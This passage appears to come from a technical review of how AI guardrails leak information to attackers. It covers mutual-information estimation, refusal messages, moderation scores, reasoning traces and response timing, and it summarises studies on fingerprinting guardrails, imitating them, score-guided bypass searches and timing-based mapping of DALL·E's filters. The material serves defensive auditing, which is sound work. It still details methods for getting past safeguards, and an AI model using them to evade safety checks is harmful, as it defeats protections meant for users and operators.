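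They also correct for running several tests at once, as an audit of many signals should. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Their Holm–Bonferroni correction lowers that chance by requiring stronger evidence.

### Neural bounds on mutual information

For long or complex responses, such as a page of visible reasoning, researchers often use neural networks to estimate mutual information. The auditor collects genuine pairs of secret and response, then shuffles them to make false pairs. A network called a critic gives each pair a score T, and training pushes it to score genuine pairs higher. For any critic,

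Mutual information ≥ (average T over genuine pairs) − ln (average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

The result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) trains the critic to maximize the right-hand side. NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, uses a looser bound that varies less between samples. InfoNCE trains the critic to pick the true pair out of a batch, so its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 5 bits for a batch of 32.

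Leakage estimates from variational estimators such as MINE can be very unstable. Song and Ermon proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) that, under some conditions, the variance of these estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. In their experiments, existing estimators also violated the data-processing inequality. An operator could therefore wrongly conclude that a coarsened response leaks more than the original, so it is risky to choose between interfaces using these estimates.

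In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 625,000 simulated datasets with known mutual information, so that it could predict mutual information directly from only 10 to 500 samples. The network needed about half as many samples as the next best method, and its uncertainty intervals were well calibrated. However, it has no general guarantee and may do worse on data unlike its training set, as guardrail responses could well be. It seems better suited to choosing which signals to test on a larger scale than to giving a final estimate.

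### Why a low estimate does not certify safety

A lower bound can establish that a guardrail leaks at least a certain amount, but not how much more it might leak. Politis and Pappas give the example of a channel that transmits one of 256 equally likely symbols in the clear, and so leaks 8 bits. A critic that scores every pair 0 produces a bound of 0 bits. This bound is valid because the true leakage is higher, but it gives no evidence about whether the channel is safe. A classifier that guesses no better than chance is equally uninformative unless separate evidence shows that it would have found a leak.

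Better critics can't fully solve this. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) considered any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They proved that when N is at least 50, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability, however large the true leakage is.

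This is because samples miss rare events. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in N samples. A system that leaks a lot can therefore differ from one that leaks little only in outcomes the sample will probably miss. A method that is reliable for every system has to return a figure low enough to be correct for the second system, even when it is measuring the first. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a manageable number of samples.

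With 1,000 samples, an assumption-free lower bound on leakage can't exceed about 27 bits, and guaranteeing a leak of 100 bits would take around 90 trillion samples. This limit matters for secrets such as a long hidden instruction, where the true leakage could be hundreds of bits, more than such a bound could show with a practical number of samples. It is irrelevant to binary feedback, which can't leak more than 1 bit per query.

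An operator needs an upper bound on leakage, but neural estimators of that bound are unreliable. The best known, CLUB, trains a network to approximate the distribution of responses, and *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) notes that it remains an upper bound only under certain conditions. *Feedback Lunch* (2025) applied CLUB to a message with 3 bits of entropy, and the estimates often exceeded 3 bits, the most that could leak. According to *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), nearest-neighbour estimators of entropy guarantee neither an upper nor a lower bound from a finite sample, because their bias depends on the unknown distribution.

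Counting in a small table gives an upper limit, as in the example of the 620 and 580 blocks. An auditor who can calculate the probability of each response under each version can also compute the leakage directly. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) starts with a finite set of equally likely secrets and updates their exact probabilities after every response. The leakage is the starting entropy minus the average entropy at the end of a session, and the only error comes from averaging over a limited number of sessions. An operator could do this for an input classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, because one run per version fills in the table. The method would not work for delays on a busy server, because nobody knows their exact distribution.

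### The largest of three lower bounds

Kaneko and Baldwin, who reported the inverse relation between leakage and queries, estimated mutual information with MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE. They reported the largest of the three estimates and called it "conservative" because it is still a lower bound.

With finite samples, these estimators are lower bounds only on average, so picking the largest of the three favours whichever erred upwards. Picking the largest would be right if each bound were exact. If the three estimates had the same mean and independent, normally distributed errors of equal spread, the largest would exceed that mean by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The real bias is probably smaller, since the three share data and a critic design.

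Calling a low estimate of leakage "conservative" also misleads defenders. The estimate is cautious for someone claiming that a system leaks, but an operator who uses it to set a query limit will overestimate how many queries an attacker needs. If the true leakage is twice the estimate, the formula gives twice the correct minimum number of queries.

Their theorem also uses the leakage of the most revealing query possible, but their experiments estimate leakage from only the prompts they tested. Unless those prompts include that query, this difference too makes the estimate low.

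### What can distort the result

The easiest mistake is to train a classifier on the delays for blocked and passed prompts when the blocked prompts may also be longer or about different topics. The classifier could then be detecting those differences, which the attacker already knows from writing the prompts. Sending the same prompts to both versions removes the problem. The auditor should also keep all responses to a given prompt in either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the classifier can score well by memorizing prompts. An outsider who can't build versions has to match prompts by length and topic, and can check the match by testing how well a classifier distinguishes blocked prompts from passed ones using only length and topic.

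Changes in server load can look like a leak. If the strict version runs in the morning and the lenient one at night, their delays will differ because of traffic. Choosing the version at random for each query prevents this, but successive measurements still affect one another through caches and queues, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an earlier tool reported a timing leak in the encryption library mbedTLS, but the tool's researchers could not find the leak in the code. The measurements were strongly correlated. The SILENT test allows for such dependence, lets the auditor set a size below which a difference doesn't matter, and uses a small pilot to estimate how many measurements a full test will need.

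Models pick each word partly by chance (random decoding), so one run per prompt isn't enough. Kaneko and Baldwin found that leakage fell as they reduced the randomness of the output, so an audit that uses less randomness than in production could understate the leakage there.

Estimators such as F-BLEAU assume that the system stays the same throughout the audit. A hosted model or classifier may change without notice, and the data would then come from two different systems. Repeating a fixed set of prompts at the start, middle and end of the audit would reveal many such changes, but would miss changes that affect only other prompts.

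The choice of queries causes the distortion that is hardest to remove. If 98 of 100 test prompts get the same response from both versions and the other two each reveal the whole bit, the average leakage is 0.02 bits per query. But an adaptive attacker who finds one of those two prompts needs only one query. Averages over sessions also hide differences. In one experiment that Politis and Pappas reviewed, an attack recovered 3.71% of tokens overall but 5.73% in the worst of three sessions. They also cite measurements on face photographs in which tuning the attack to the defence multiplied the measured leakage by between 1.16 and 6.59.

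An audit should therefore report the most revealing prompts as well as the average, and measure those prompts again with fresh runs, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually too high. It should also test an adaptive attacker. The auditor can let an attack program query a randomly chosen version a fixed number of times, then treat the whole transcript as one response and record how often the program identifies the right version. This gives only a lower bound on the leakage, since a better program might have chosen more revealing queries.

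## Blocks and refusal messages

The least a guardrail can return is a block with no message, code or score. An auditor can estimate the leakage by counting blocks, but doesn't need to if the guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. The leakage then depends only on how likely the attacker thought a block was.

### The information in a bare block

Suppose an attacker thinks the guardrail will block a prompt with probability p. If the guardrail's settings fully determine the verdict, anyone who knew the settings would know the verdict too. The mutual information between the two is then just the entropy of the verdict, a simplification that lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) derive for deterministic programs in general:

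h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Chance of a block, in the attacker's view | Average leakage (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.469 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.081 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 |

A bare block leaks at most 1 bit on average, and only when the attacker thinks either verdict is equally likely. An attacker who is certain of a block learns nothing from getting one. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the extreme case of a login page that checks a guess at a random 64-bit password. The page almost always rejects the guess, so its answer leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits.

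Any randomness in the guardrail lowers the figure. In the earlier example of a coin toss between a strict and a lenient guardrail, the attacker expected a block three times in four, and h(0.75) is 0.81 bits. The lenient guardrail blocked at random half the time, which accounts for 0.5 of those bits on average and leaves the 0.31 bits calculated before.

The formula explains why ordinary use reveals little and why blind search is slow. Anthropic's final classifier system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, so each verdict leaks about 0.006 bits to a caller who expects blocks at that rate. Red-teamers found serious flaws in Anthropic's older classifiers at a rate of roughly one per 53,000 prompts. If harmful prompts get through at that rate in a blind search, each attempt leaks about 0.0003 bits, because the attacker already expected nearly every block. An attacker learns far more from prompts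 whose verdict is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute has built an attack that works from binary feedback alone.

### What a message adds

Most refusals come with some text or a code. If the guardrail's settings determine the message as well as the verdict, the leakage becomes

h(p) + p × (entropy of the message, given a block)

An apology that never changes has zero entropy, so it gives the attacker no information beyond the block itself. If each refusal instead names one of five policy areas, and the attacker thinks a block has a 50% chance and all five areas are equally likely, the label has an entropy of 2.32 bits. It appears half the time, so the total entropy rises from 1 bit to 2.16 bits.

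In practice, the attacker can usually guess the label because they wrote the prompt. Someone who asks about a virus and is 95% sure that any refusal will name biology gains only about 0.19 bits from the label. An unexpected label reveals more. If a chemistry question were labeled a cyber risk, the attacker would learn something about how the classifier categorizes text.

The form of a refusal can also identify the component that produced it, which may matter more to an attacker than the stated reason.

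### Guardrail or model

Outsiders often can't tell a guardrail's block from the model's own refusal. Zhang and colleagues could count blocks exactly because they ran the guardrails themselves. In one test, they put WildGuard, a downloadable text guardrail, in front of an open model and sent 100 attack prompts. WildGuard blocked 28 and the model refused 34 of the remaining 72, so the guardrail accounted for fewer than half of the 62 rejections.

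Their counts show how much the guardrail is protected by ambiguity about which component refused. If the caller could see which component had refused, each response would reveal WildGuard's verdict on that prompt, which carries 0.86 bits of information at a 28% block rate. If the caller saw only "refused" or "answered", an answer would still prove that WildGuard had passed the prompt, but after a refusal the odds that WildGuard had blocked it would be close to even. The response would leak only 0.24 bits about the verdict. Both figures assume the caller could not predict which prompts WildGuard would block.

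Hackett and Garraghan tried to resolve this ambiguity using only the system's responses. Each run used 40 prompts. Ten were harmless and provided a baseline, and the other 30 were split equally among prompt injection (text that tries to override the system's instructions), jailbreaks and toxic content. They then tested whether responses to each malicious set differed statistically from the baseline in status codes, headers, repeated wording or timing. The combination of signals that changed gave them a fingerprint of that system's blocks, which they could compare with later refusals.

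Hackett and Garraghan's 162 test systems combined nine guardrails, six styles of blocking and three models. The full method detected every guardrail, but simpler methods did worse. According to the summary their company published, a method that used only HTTP signals detected 67% of the guardrails. An AI model that judged the response text detected 86%, but it also reported a guardrail in 33% of the unguarded controls.

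The 67% is what a method would score if it caught four of the six blocking styles every time and never caught the other two. It may therefore reflect which styles the researchers included more than how often live services expose a block in their status codes. The control group also looks small. With three models, there may have been only three unguarded systems, in which case the AI judge's 33% is one false alarm and the full method was tested for false alarms only three times. With no false alarms in three trials, the true rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

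Other tools that check only the HTTP layer have the same problem. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) describes a security scanner whose detection score counts only error codes, so it misses any refusal that arrives with status 200 and an explanation in the body. Another part of the same scanner counted refusal messages as evidence that an attack had worked.

Hackett and Garraghan report an average F1 score of 98% for telling guardrail blocks from model refusals on prompts they had not used to build the fingerprints. F1 combines the share of suspected guardrail blocks that were real with the share of real blocks that the method found. The score was 100% for five of the nine guardrails. If a fingerprint labelled refusals correctly 98% of the time in the WildGuard example, the caller would recover 0.77 of the 0.86 bits. Merging the two kinds of refusal therefore offers little protection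 if they still differ in wording or format.

Both researchers have a commercial interest in this result. SEAL Lab, their research group at Lancaster University, lists Hackett as a founding engineer of Mindgard and Garraghan as its founder and chief science officer. Mindgard tests AI systems for weaknesses and has raised $30 million from investors, according to Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*. Their finding that testers need reconnaissance before an attack supports the case for that kind of testing. The basic result is still believable, since a fixed apology that appears only after malicious prompts is easy to spot.

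The model's own refusals can also leak what developers trained it to forget. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model may refuse questions about a forgotten subject so distinctively that an outsider can work out what the subject was.

### Identifying the guardrail

An attacker who can recognize a guardrail's blocks may be able to identify the product from their pattern. Yang and colleagues (*Findings of ACL*, July 2026) considered four candidates: WildGuard and three versions of LlamaGuard, Meta's downloadable guardrail. For each candidate, they prepared 50 harmless prompts that it tends to flag but other guardrails tend to pass. A system that refuses most of these prompts probably contains that candidate.

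They express the resemblance as a match score. If the system refuses a share r of the prompts, and the candidate refuses a share c when tested on its own, then

Match score = (the smaller of r and c, divided by c)²

A score above 0.5 counts as a match, which requires the system to refuse at least 71% as often as the candidate does. The researchers tested each candidate on systems with no guardrail and on systems with one of ten guardrails, using two models, and every classification was correct. The method also made no errors on 36 systems that combined input and output guardrails.

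The scores were less clear-cut for related products. Two guardrails from the Aegis family, which Nvidia built by further training LlamaGuard, scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the LlamaGuard test. Yang and colleagues count these as correct because they were looking for a guardrail or anything derived from it. An attacker would therefore learn the family but not necessarily the exact version, and further training may have changed what the guardrail blocks. In the tests of output guardrails, LlamaGuard3 scored 0.44 on the prompts prepared for LlamaGuard2, which is close to the threshold.

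Identifying the guardrail takes very little information. If the eleven possibilities (no guardrail or one of ten) are equally likely, naming the right one takes 3.46 bits. The four tests reveal only about 2 bits, since they don't separate LlamaGuard from the two Aegis guardrails or distinguish among the five possibilities that match no candidate. The tests use 200 prompts, mostly to make the answer reliable, so the average is about 0.01 bits per query, far below the limit of 1 bit.

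Those 2 bits can still help an attacker more than thousands of individual verdicts, because they identify which downloaded copy to study. The rest of the information about the target's boundary comes from that copy without passing through the response channel. The number of bits leaked is therefore a poor measure of the harm here, and a gain function that rewards the attacker for having a working copy would be a better one.

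The method requires the attacker to have a copy of the candidate guardrail, in order to find prompts that only it flags. Yang and colleagues did not test rule-based filters or external moderation services, and they call fully proprietary guardrails a harder problem. Their results provide little evidence about companies that train their own classifiers and keep them private. The threat is realistic for many smaller operators, since the researchers counted 335,571 downloads of LlamaGuard3 in March 2025.

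### Copying the rules

An attacker who faces a private guardrail can try to train an imitation of it. Yao and colleagues did this with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and reported a rule-matching rate above 0.92. They calculated that rate on multiple-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, not on blocking decisions. A copy could give the same answers as ChatGPT to every question and still block different prompts.

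The copies also learned from more than visible blocks. In the most effective version of the attack, the researchers had the commercial system grade the copy's answers from 0 to 6 in half-point steps. With 13 possible values, each grade can carry up to 3.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for a bare block. The grade also comes from the model, which need not follow the same rules as any separate guardrail. The study counts a model's safety training as a type of guardrail, so its copies are best described as imitating the behaviour of the whole system.

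The copy resembled ChatGPT less closely on other measurements in the study. When Yao and colleagues used LlamaGuard to score replies to jailbreak prompts, ChatGPT's replies had a toxicity of 0.025 and the copy's had 0.201, about eight times as much. The copy did better than those made by rival extraction methods, the best of which scored 0.254, but its score was closer to theirs than to ChatGPT's. The gap was smaller on prompts that try to inject instructions, where ChatGPT scored 0.164 and the copy scored 0.219.

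The copies also distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones with 84% to 90% accuracy. This accuracy is measured against the correct labels, but an attacker needs to know how closely a copy matches the original guardrail's decisions. Two guardrails can both be 90% accurate and share all of their mistakes or none of them.

A copy helps an attacker find harmful prompts that the original wrongly passes only if the two tend to make the same mistakes. The copy of ChatGPT missed 15% of malicious prompts in the jailbreak test. Suppose the original misses 2%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of the prompts that fool the copy will also fool the original, and the attacker would do just as well by picking malicious prompts at random. If the copy shares all of the original's mistakes, the figure rises to 2 in 15, or about 13%, and the attacker needs to try less than a sixth as many prompts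 on average. Yao and colleagues' accuracy figures are consistent with either case. To find out which is true, a study would have to send the original prompts that fool the copy and compare their success rate with that of malicious prompts chosen without the copy.

An attacker who sees only blocks also gets diminishing returns from imitating the safeguard. When the copy predicts 90% of the original's verdicts correctly, each new verdict leaks up to 0.47 bits. At 99%, each leaks up to 0.08 bits. The remaining disagreements probably include the mistakes the attacker most wants to find, but ordinary prompts seldom reveal them.

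### Architecture and the decision boundary

An attacker can learn two kinds of facts from refusals, and they require very different numbers of queries. The first kind concerns the architecture, such as whether a guardrail exists, which product it is and whether it produces a given style of refusal. These questions have few possible answers, and the answers are the same for every prompt, so an attacker can repeat a test until the noise averages out. A few dozen prompts may be enough.

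The decision boundary determines, for every possible prompt, whether the safeguard blocks it. With binary feedback, 4,000 queries yield at most 4,000 bits about that boundary. Each verdict is conclusive only for the prompt the attacker sent, and whether it also holds for similar prompts depends on how regular the boundary is. This explains why 40 prompts are enough to detect a guardrail, while finding each serious flaw took tens of thousands of queries.

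Knowing the architecture can still save an attacker work in finding the boundary. The attacker may be able to download the guardrail, or may discover a kind of input that it never reads. Zhang and colleagues sent two text-only guardrails 300 requests in such a form, ranging from plainly harmful to ordinary, and neither guardrail blocked any. Those verdicts leaked nothing about the guardrails' boundaries for text, because they would have been the same wherever the boundaries were. But an attacker who learned of the gap would not need to find the boundary if the model behind the guardrail answered such requests.

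An operator can hide much of a safeguard's architecture by giving every refusal the same form. The boundary between what the system will and won't answer is harder to hide, because callers can usually tell whether they got an answer. Uniform refusals still leak up to 1 bit per query about this boundary, unless the operator secretly weakens the answers, as Anthropic briefly did with Claude Fable 5.

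## Scores, probabilities and visible reasoning

If a guardrail returns only a block, an attacker can't tell whether it nearly passed the request or was certain to reject it. A score shows how close the request came to passing. If the attacker changes a blocked request and its score falls from 0.95 to 0.81, they can tell that the change helped, even though the guardrail blocked both versions.

### How a score guides a search

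Suppose an attacker can make ten possible changes to a blocked request, and only one particular set of three gets it through. An attacker who sees only whether each request is blocked has to try the 120 possible sets of three one by one, which takes 60.5 attempts on average. If the attacker also sees a score that each right change lowers and each wrong one raises, they can try the changes one at a time, keep those that lower the score, and finish in at most 11 queries, including one to score the original request.

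The difference is large because the attacker can predict most blocks. The first set has a 1 in 120 chance of getting through, so its verdict leaks only 0.07 bits about which set is right. Whether the score rose or fell is also a yes-or-no answer, but it is much harder to predict. The first single change has a 3 in 10 chance of being right, so that answer leaks 0.88 bits. If one change were enough, both attackers would try the ten in turn, and the scores would save no attempts.

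A score with n levels leaks at most log₂ n bits per query. Rounding lowers that limit and hides small improvements. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the guardrail blocks at 0.5 and above, and blocked requests are spread evenly over that range. The table gives the chance that the caller sees any difference when a change to a blocked request lowers its score by 0.03.

| Equal levels | Most bits per query | Chance that the fall is visible |
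|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 2 | 12% |
| 16 | 4 | 48% |
| Unrounded | No useful limit | 100% |

With two levels, the score is just the block decision, so the fall is visible only if it gets the request through.

As with category labels, a level that the attacker can mostly predict leaks far less than the limit.

### What moderation interfaces return

OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free interface that returns a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Developers can also request these scores alongside a generated reply. The interface doesn't return its cut-offs, but the flags and scores narrow them down. In OpenAI's sample output for a frame from a war film, the model flags violence, which scores 0.86, but not graphic violence, which scores 0.38. If each flag depends only on its score, the cut-off for violence is at most 0.86 and the cut-off for graphic violence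 is above 0.38. More responses would narrow both ranges.

Google's Gemini models can return two scores per category, one for the probability that a reply is harmful and one for its severity. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the interface rounds both to one decimal place, but the sample outputs on the same page have many more digits, including a probability score of 0.95422274 for dangerous content in a blocked reply. The filter withholds the reply's text but still returns the scores. When Gemini blocks a prompt, the caller gets only a reason code.

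Amazon and Microsoft offer coarser scores. AWS's *Score definitions* lists six possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for each of five kinds of harmful content and three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* documents an older format that gives one of four confidence levels in words. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a text classifier that rates severity from 0 to 7 and can merge adjacent levels, so that the caller sees only 0, 2, 4 or 6.

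| Interface | Values per score | Most bits per score |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety, merged levels | 4 | 2 |
| Amazon Bedrock, newer checks | 6 | 2.58 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, full scale | 8 | 3 |
| Gemini, if rounded to one decimal | 11 | 3.46 |
| OpenAI moderation | Unrounded | No useful limit |

These limits add up across categories, so Amazon's eight scores could carry up to 20.7 bits per response, compared with 1 bit for a block-or-allow decision. The real figure is much lower, because most requests score near zero in most categories and the attacker knows roughly what they wrote.

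Even if an app hides these scores from its users, an attacker who knows which moderation model it uses may be able to score drafts through their own developer account. While the attacker tests drafts this way, the app's responses leak nothing and its operator sees no suspicious traffic.

### Searching with and without probabilities

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probabilities help an attacker get requests past a text guardrail. They compared Jev, a guardrail from TypeSafe AI, with general-purpose models instructed to do the same job. A developer defines questions in advance, such as whether a message asks for help with breaking the law, and Jev returns a probability for each answer, without any text. A published policy converts these probabilities into one of four actions: pass, send to a human reviewer, block, or direct the user to support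 if the message suggests self-harm.

For each system, the researchers took the 50 blocked requests closest to the cut-off and ran an automated search that modified each one, with at most eight queries per request. They ran the search once with probabilities as feedback and once with only the action as feedback.

| Feedback | Successes against Jev | Successes against GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
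| Action only | 4 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

Successful searches against Jev took a median of 4 queries with probabilities and 6 without. Li and colleagues conclude that exposing the probabilities did not make the search more successful.

That is a fair description of this search, but the sample is too small to show that probabilities don't help in general. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of probabilities on the success rate is about −9 to +13 percentage points for Jev and −23 to +11 for GPT-6 Astra. The medians are even less certain because they come from five and four successes.

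A score could also do little to help the search, which had a pool of only nine changes and tried them in random order. The probabilities could affect which changes it kept but not which it tried next. The search followed only one of the five answers that determine Jev's action, but a version that took all five into account did no better, with 3 successes against Jev and 10 against GPT-6 Astra.

Most of the requests weren't very close to the cut-off either. Only 5 of the 79 requests that Jev blocked were within 0.2 of the cut-off, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1, so at least 45 of the 50 in the search were further away. Eight queries may have been too few to get most of those requests through with any kind of feedback.

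The action-only feedback also gave an attacker more information than a block alone, because a move from "block" to "review" would show that a change had helped. Li and colleagues repeated the search on phishing emails, where the only possible actions were "phishing" and "legitimate", so the feedback without probabilities was binary. Against Jev, the search succeeded on 6 or 7 of 50 emails, depending on the kind of feedback, which again suggests little benefit from probabilities.

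Noise limits what an attacker can learn from a score. When the researchers resent the same requests to Jev, its exact severity score changed 75% of the time, though its action changed only 1% of the time. A small fall in the score may therefore be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra's action changed on 7.5% of repeats, so some of the successful attacks on it may also have been due to chance. Its probabilities were less informative than a classifier's, because it wrote them as part of its answer.

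Another of their tests shows that scores can reveal an attacker's progress even when decisions barely change. Each system had to choose between finishing a user's task and taking an action that an attacker had suggested in a document. No system chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time, but the attacker's text raised Jev's average probability for that action by 0.064. An attacker who saw only the choices would have had almost no sign that the text had any effect.

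### A larger benefit on images

Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *VisualJevBench*, found that scores clearly helped attacks on a later version of Jev that accepts images. They asked it questions about pictures, such as whether a statement was true or where an object was, and altered the pictures without changing the right answer. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at least two of up to three trials, which makes lucky successes less likely.

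Their search ranked earlier attempts and built new ones from the best. Attempts that had produced wrong answers ranked first, and Jev's numerical outputs broke ties. The numbers therefore mattered most before any attempt had worked, when an attacker with only binary feedback would have no reason to prefer one failed attempt to another.

| | With numerical feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50.75% | 38.63% |
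| Average queries per image | 7.2 | 13.6 |

Removing the numerical feedback cut the success rate by 12.12 percentage points and nearly doubled the number of queries. Fixed alterations, which involved no search, succeeded about 36% of the time. The full search raised that rate by nearly 15 points, but searching without numerical feedback raised it by fewer than 3.

This comparison may overstate the value of scores, because Zeng and colleagues removed the feedback from a search designed to use it. An attacker who expected binary feedback would choose a different method. Research on image classifiers has long distinguished score-based attacks, which use the classifier's probabilities, from decision-based attacks, which use only its final label. Decision-based attacks work because an attacker can roughly locate the boundary from many yes-or-no answers, but they usually need more queries than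 score-based attacks.

The experiment also used questions about ordinary visual content, with no harmful requests to block, so a wrong answer about an object's position is not a guardrail bypass.

### How both results can hold

Scores are more useful when a search has more options to choose from. Li and colleagues' search had nine possible changes and at most eight queries, so it could try nearly all of them whatever the feedback. This resembles the case where a single change is enough and scores save no queries. Zeng and colleagues searched combinations of several settings. The combinations mattered, because the success rate fell to 42.7% when they disabled the steps that altered or combined settings jointly. Scores are most useful in this kind of search because they identify partly successful attempts to build on.

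The two results are also statistically compatible for Jev, since a gain of 12 points lies just inside Li and colleagues' interval of −9 to +13. The same gain lies just outside their interval for GPT-6 Astra, but that model's probabilities were self-reported and its decisions were noisier.

Both studies found that successful attacks needed fewer queries when the attacker could see scores, although Li and colleagues' evidence for this is thin. When the query budget is tight, needing fewer queries can also raise the success rate, because some searches finish that would otherwise have run out. With a larger budget, an attacker with binary feedback might catch up. An operator therefore can't assume that hiding scores will prevent the attacks that scores make easier, and Li and colleagues' result doesn't show that exposing scores is safe.

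### Token probabilities and reasoning traces

Some interfaces return token probabilities, which show how likely the model was to write each possible next token. If a guardrail is a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" works as a score. If the main model declines a request in its own words, the probability of the refusal's opening words can show how close the model came to answering. But the main model's token probabilities don't directly reveal how a separate classifier scored the request.

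A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A score can show how far a request is from the cut-off, but a trace may also show why, for example by naming the rule the model applied or the phrase that counted against the request. In the example with 120 possible sets of changes, a trace that identified the right set would reveal all 6.9 bits at once.

The log₂ n limit is of little use for traces because so many texts are possible. A trace of 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, could carry up to about 1,660 bits. Repetition of the request and random variation in wording use most of that capacity, so an auditor has to estimate the leakage from samples, as Kaneko and Baldwin did for both traces and token probabilities. A trace may also give the wrong reason for a refusal, and an attacker who trusted it would then waste queries. If a separate classifier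 blocked the request, the model's trace may contain no information about that decision.

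## Response time

A caller who gets no score, message or reasoning can still time the response. The delay depends on which components handled the request, so it can show which one produced a refusal even when all refusals look alike.

### Where the time goes

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) breaks down the delay in a guarded system into the input check, the model, the output check and the network time for reaching the checks. A request that stops early skips the later steps. Suppose the network takes 100 ms in total, each check takes 50 ms, and the model needs 1 second for a short refusal and 10 seconds for a full answer. If the service sends nothing until it has finished, the caller sees these delays:

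| What happened | Delay |
|---|---|
| The input check blocks the request | 0.15 s |
| The model declines in a sentence | 1.2 s |
| The output check blocks the full answer | 10.2 s |
| Everything passes | 10.2 s |

Even if both checks send the same apology, the delay shows which one sent it. A chain of input filters adds more stages that can refuse a request, each with its own typical delay. A guardrail that reads the reply as the model writes it makes it harder to tell which stage refused. *PGuard* (2026) describes one that made 86.3% of its detections of unsafe replies within the first 10% of the text. In the example, a block that early would arrive after little more than a second, at about the same time as the model's own refusal.

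Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, measured response times for a model that analyses security logs. Each check was a full call to a language model. Blocked inputs came back in about 0.5 seconds, after one call, while requests that passed needed three calls and took about 10 to 15 seconds. That gap is wide enough to tell from a single response time whether the input check blocked the request. The system ran on one Apple computer, so a commercial service would probably be faster, but it would still skip the remaining calls after blocking an input.

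Dedicated guardrails are much quicker. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *REALGUARD* that the three sizes of their guardrail take 27, 49 and 57 ms per input, while GuardReasoner-8B, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, takes 792 ms. They measured these times in batches of eight inputs, so a single caller might wait longer. A fast guardrail adds less time than many network connections do, and even the slow one adds little compared with an answer that takes ten seconds to write. A caller can easily tell from the response time whether the model wrote a long answer, but may struggle to tell whether a fast guardrail ran.

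A guardrail's own delay can also vary with the request. GuardReasoner-8B writes about 285 tokens per verdict at 2.8 ms per token, so a verdict that needs 30 more tokens takes roughly 80 ms longer. If borderline requests need more reasoning, the delay weakly indicates how close a request is to the guardrail's decision boundary. REALGUARD also adjusts its number of reasoning steps to the input, but it averages only two or three, so there is less variation in delay to measure.

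### The DALL·E study

Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, used response times to work out the order of the safety filters in OpenAI's image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. OpenAI had not published the design.

Researchers took 25 terms that DALL·E 2 always refused and paired each with a variant that it also refused. They alternated between the two, with five repetitions, so that changes in server load would affect both, and compared the median delays. The system refused every original term within 0.25 seconds and every variant later than that. They concluded that the system first checks a list of banned words and then applies a slower filter. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), although the paper reports a total of 100 requests, which is too few for the design it describes. The researchers only suggest that the slower filter may compare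 the prompt's meaning with known harmful topics.

DALL·E 3 has a language model rewrite each prompt before it generates an image. In 3,329 requests, most refusals arrived within 5 seconds, but a small cluster arrived at about 12.5 seconds, just after the most common time for a finished image. Villa and colleagues inferred that a late filter inspects the generated image. The fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with under 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. Because the DALL·E 2 time includes network delay, the extra time probably came from DALL·E 3 itself. The language model may rewrite the prompt before any filter runs, or the first filter may be slower than DALL·E 2's.

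They also found that ChatGPT sent users' browsers internal messages that it didn't display, which let them time the rewriting and the image generation separately. Across 362 runs, a cut-off of 4.8 seconds separated the durations of the two stages with an F1 score of 0.99. In the 40 errors they then collected, the content-policy errors came before 4.8 seconds and all the errors reporting a problem with DALL·E came after, which again suggested an early text filter and a late image filter.

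The 0.99 measures how well the cut-off separates two kinds of duration in the data used to choose it, not the probability that the inferred design is right. Some of the late errors could also be ordinary failures to generate an image. The study gives good evidence that DALL·E refused prompts at more than one stage, but weaker evidence about what each filter does. The researchers couldn't check their final diagram, which has four filters, because they had no access to OpenAI's system.

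An attacker may not need the full diagram, because a longer delay roughly means the prompt has passed more filters, as Villa and colleagues point out. If a change to a prompt moves its refusal from 0.2 seconds to 2 seconds, the attacker can see progress that the refusal alone would not show. The attacker can then use the delay like a coarse score to guide a search.

Hackett and Garraghan found response time less reliable than HTTP fields and wording for detecting a guardrail, because a model without one sometimes gives short answers to malicious prompts. A caller who assumed that every quick refusal came from a guardrail would then detect one that didn't exist. Hackett and Garraghan also estimated the time per generated token, which should help because a model writes even a short refusal at its usual speed.

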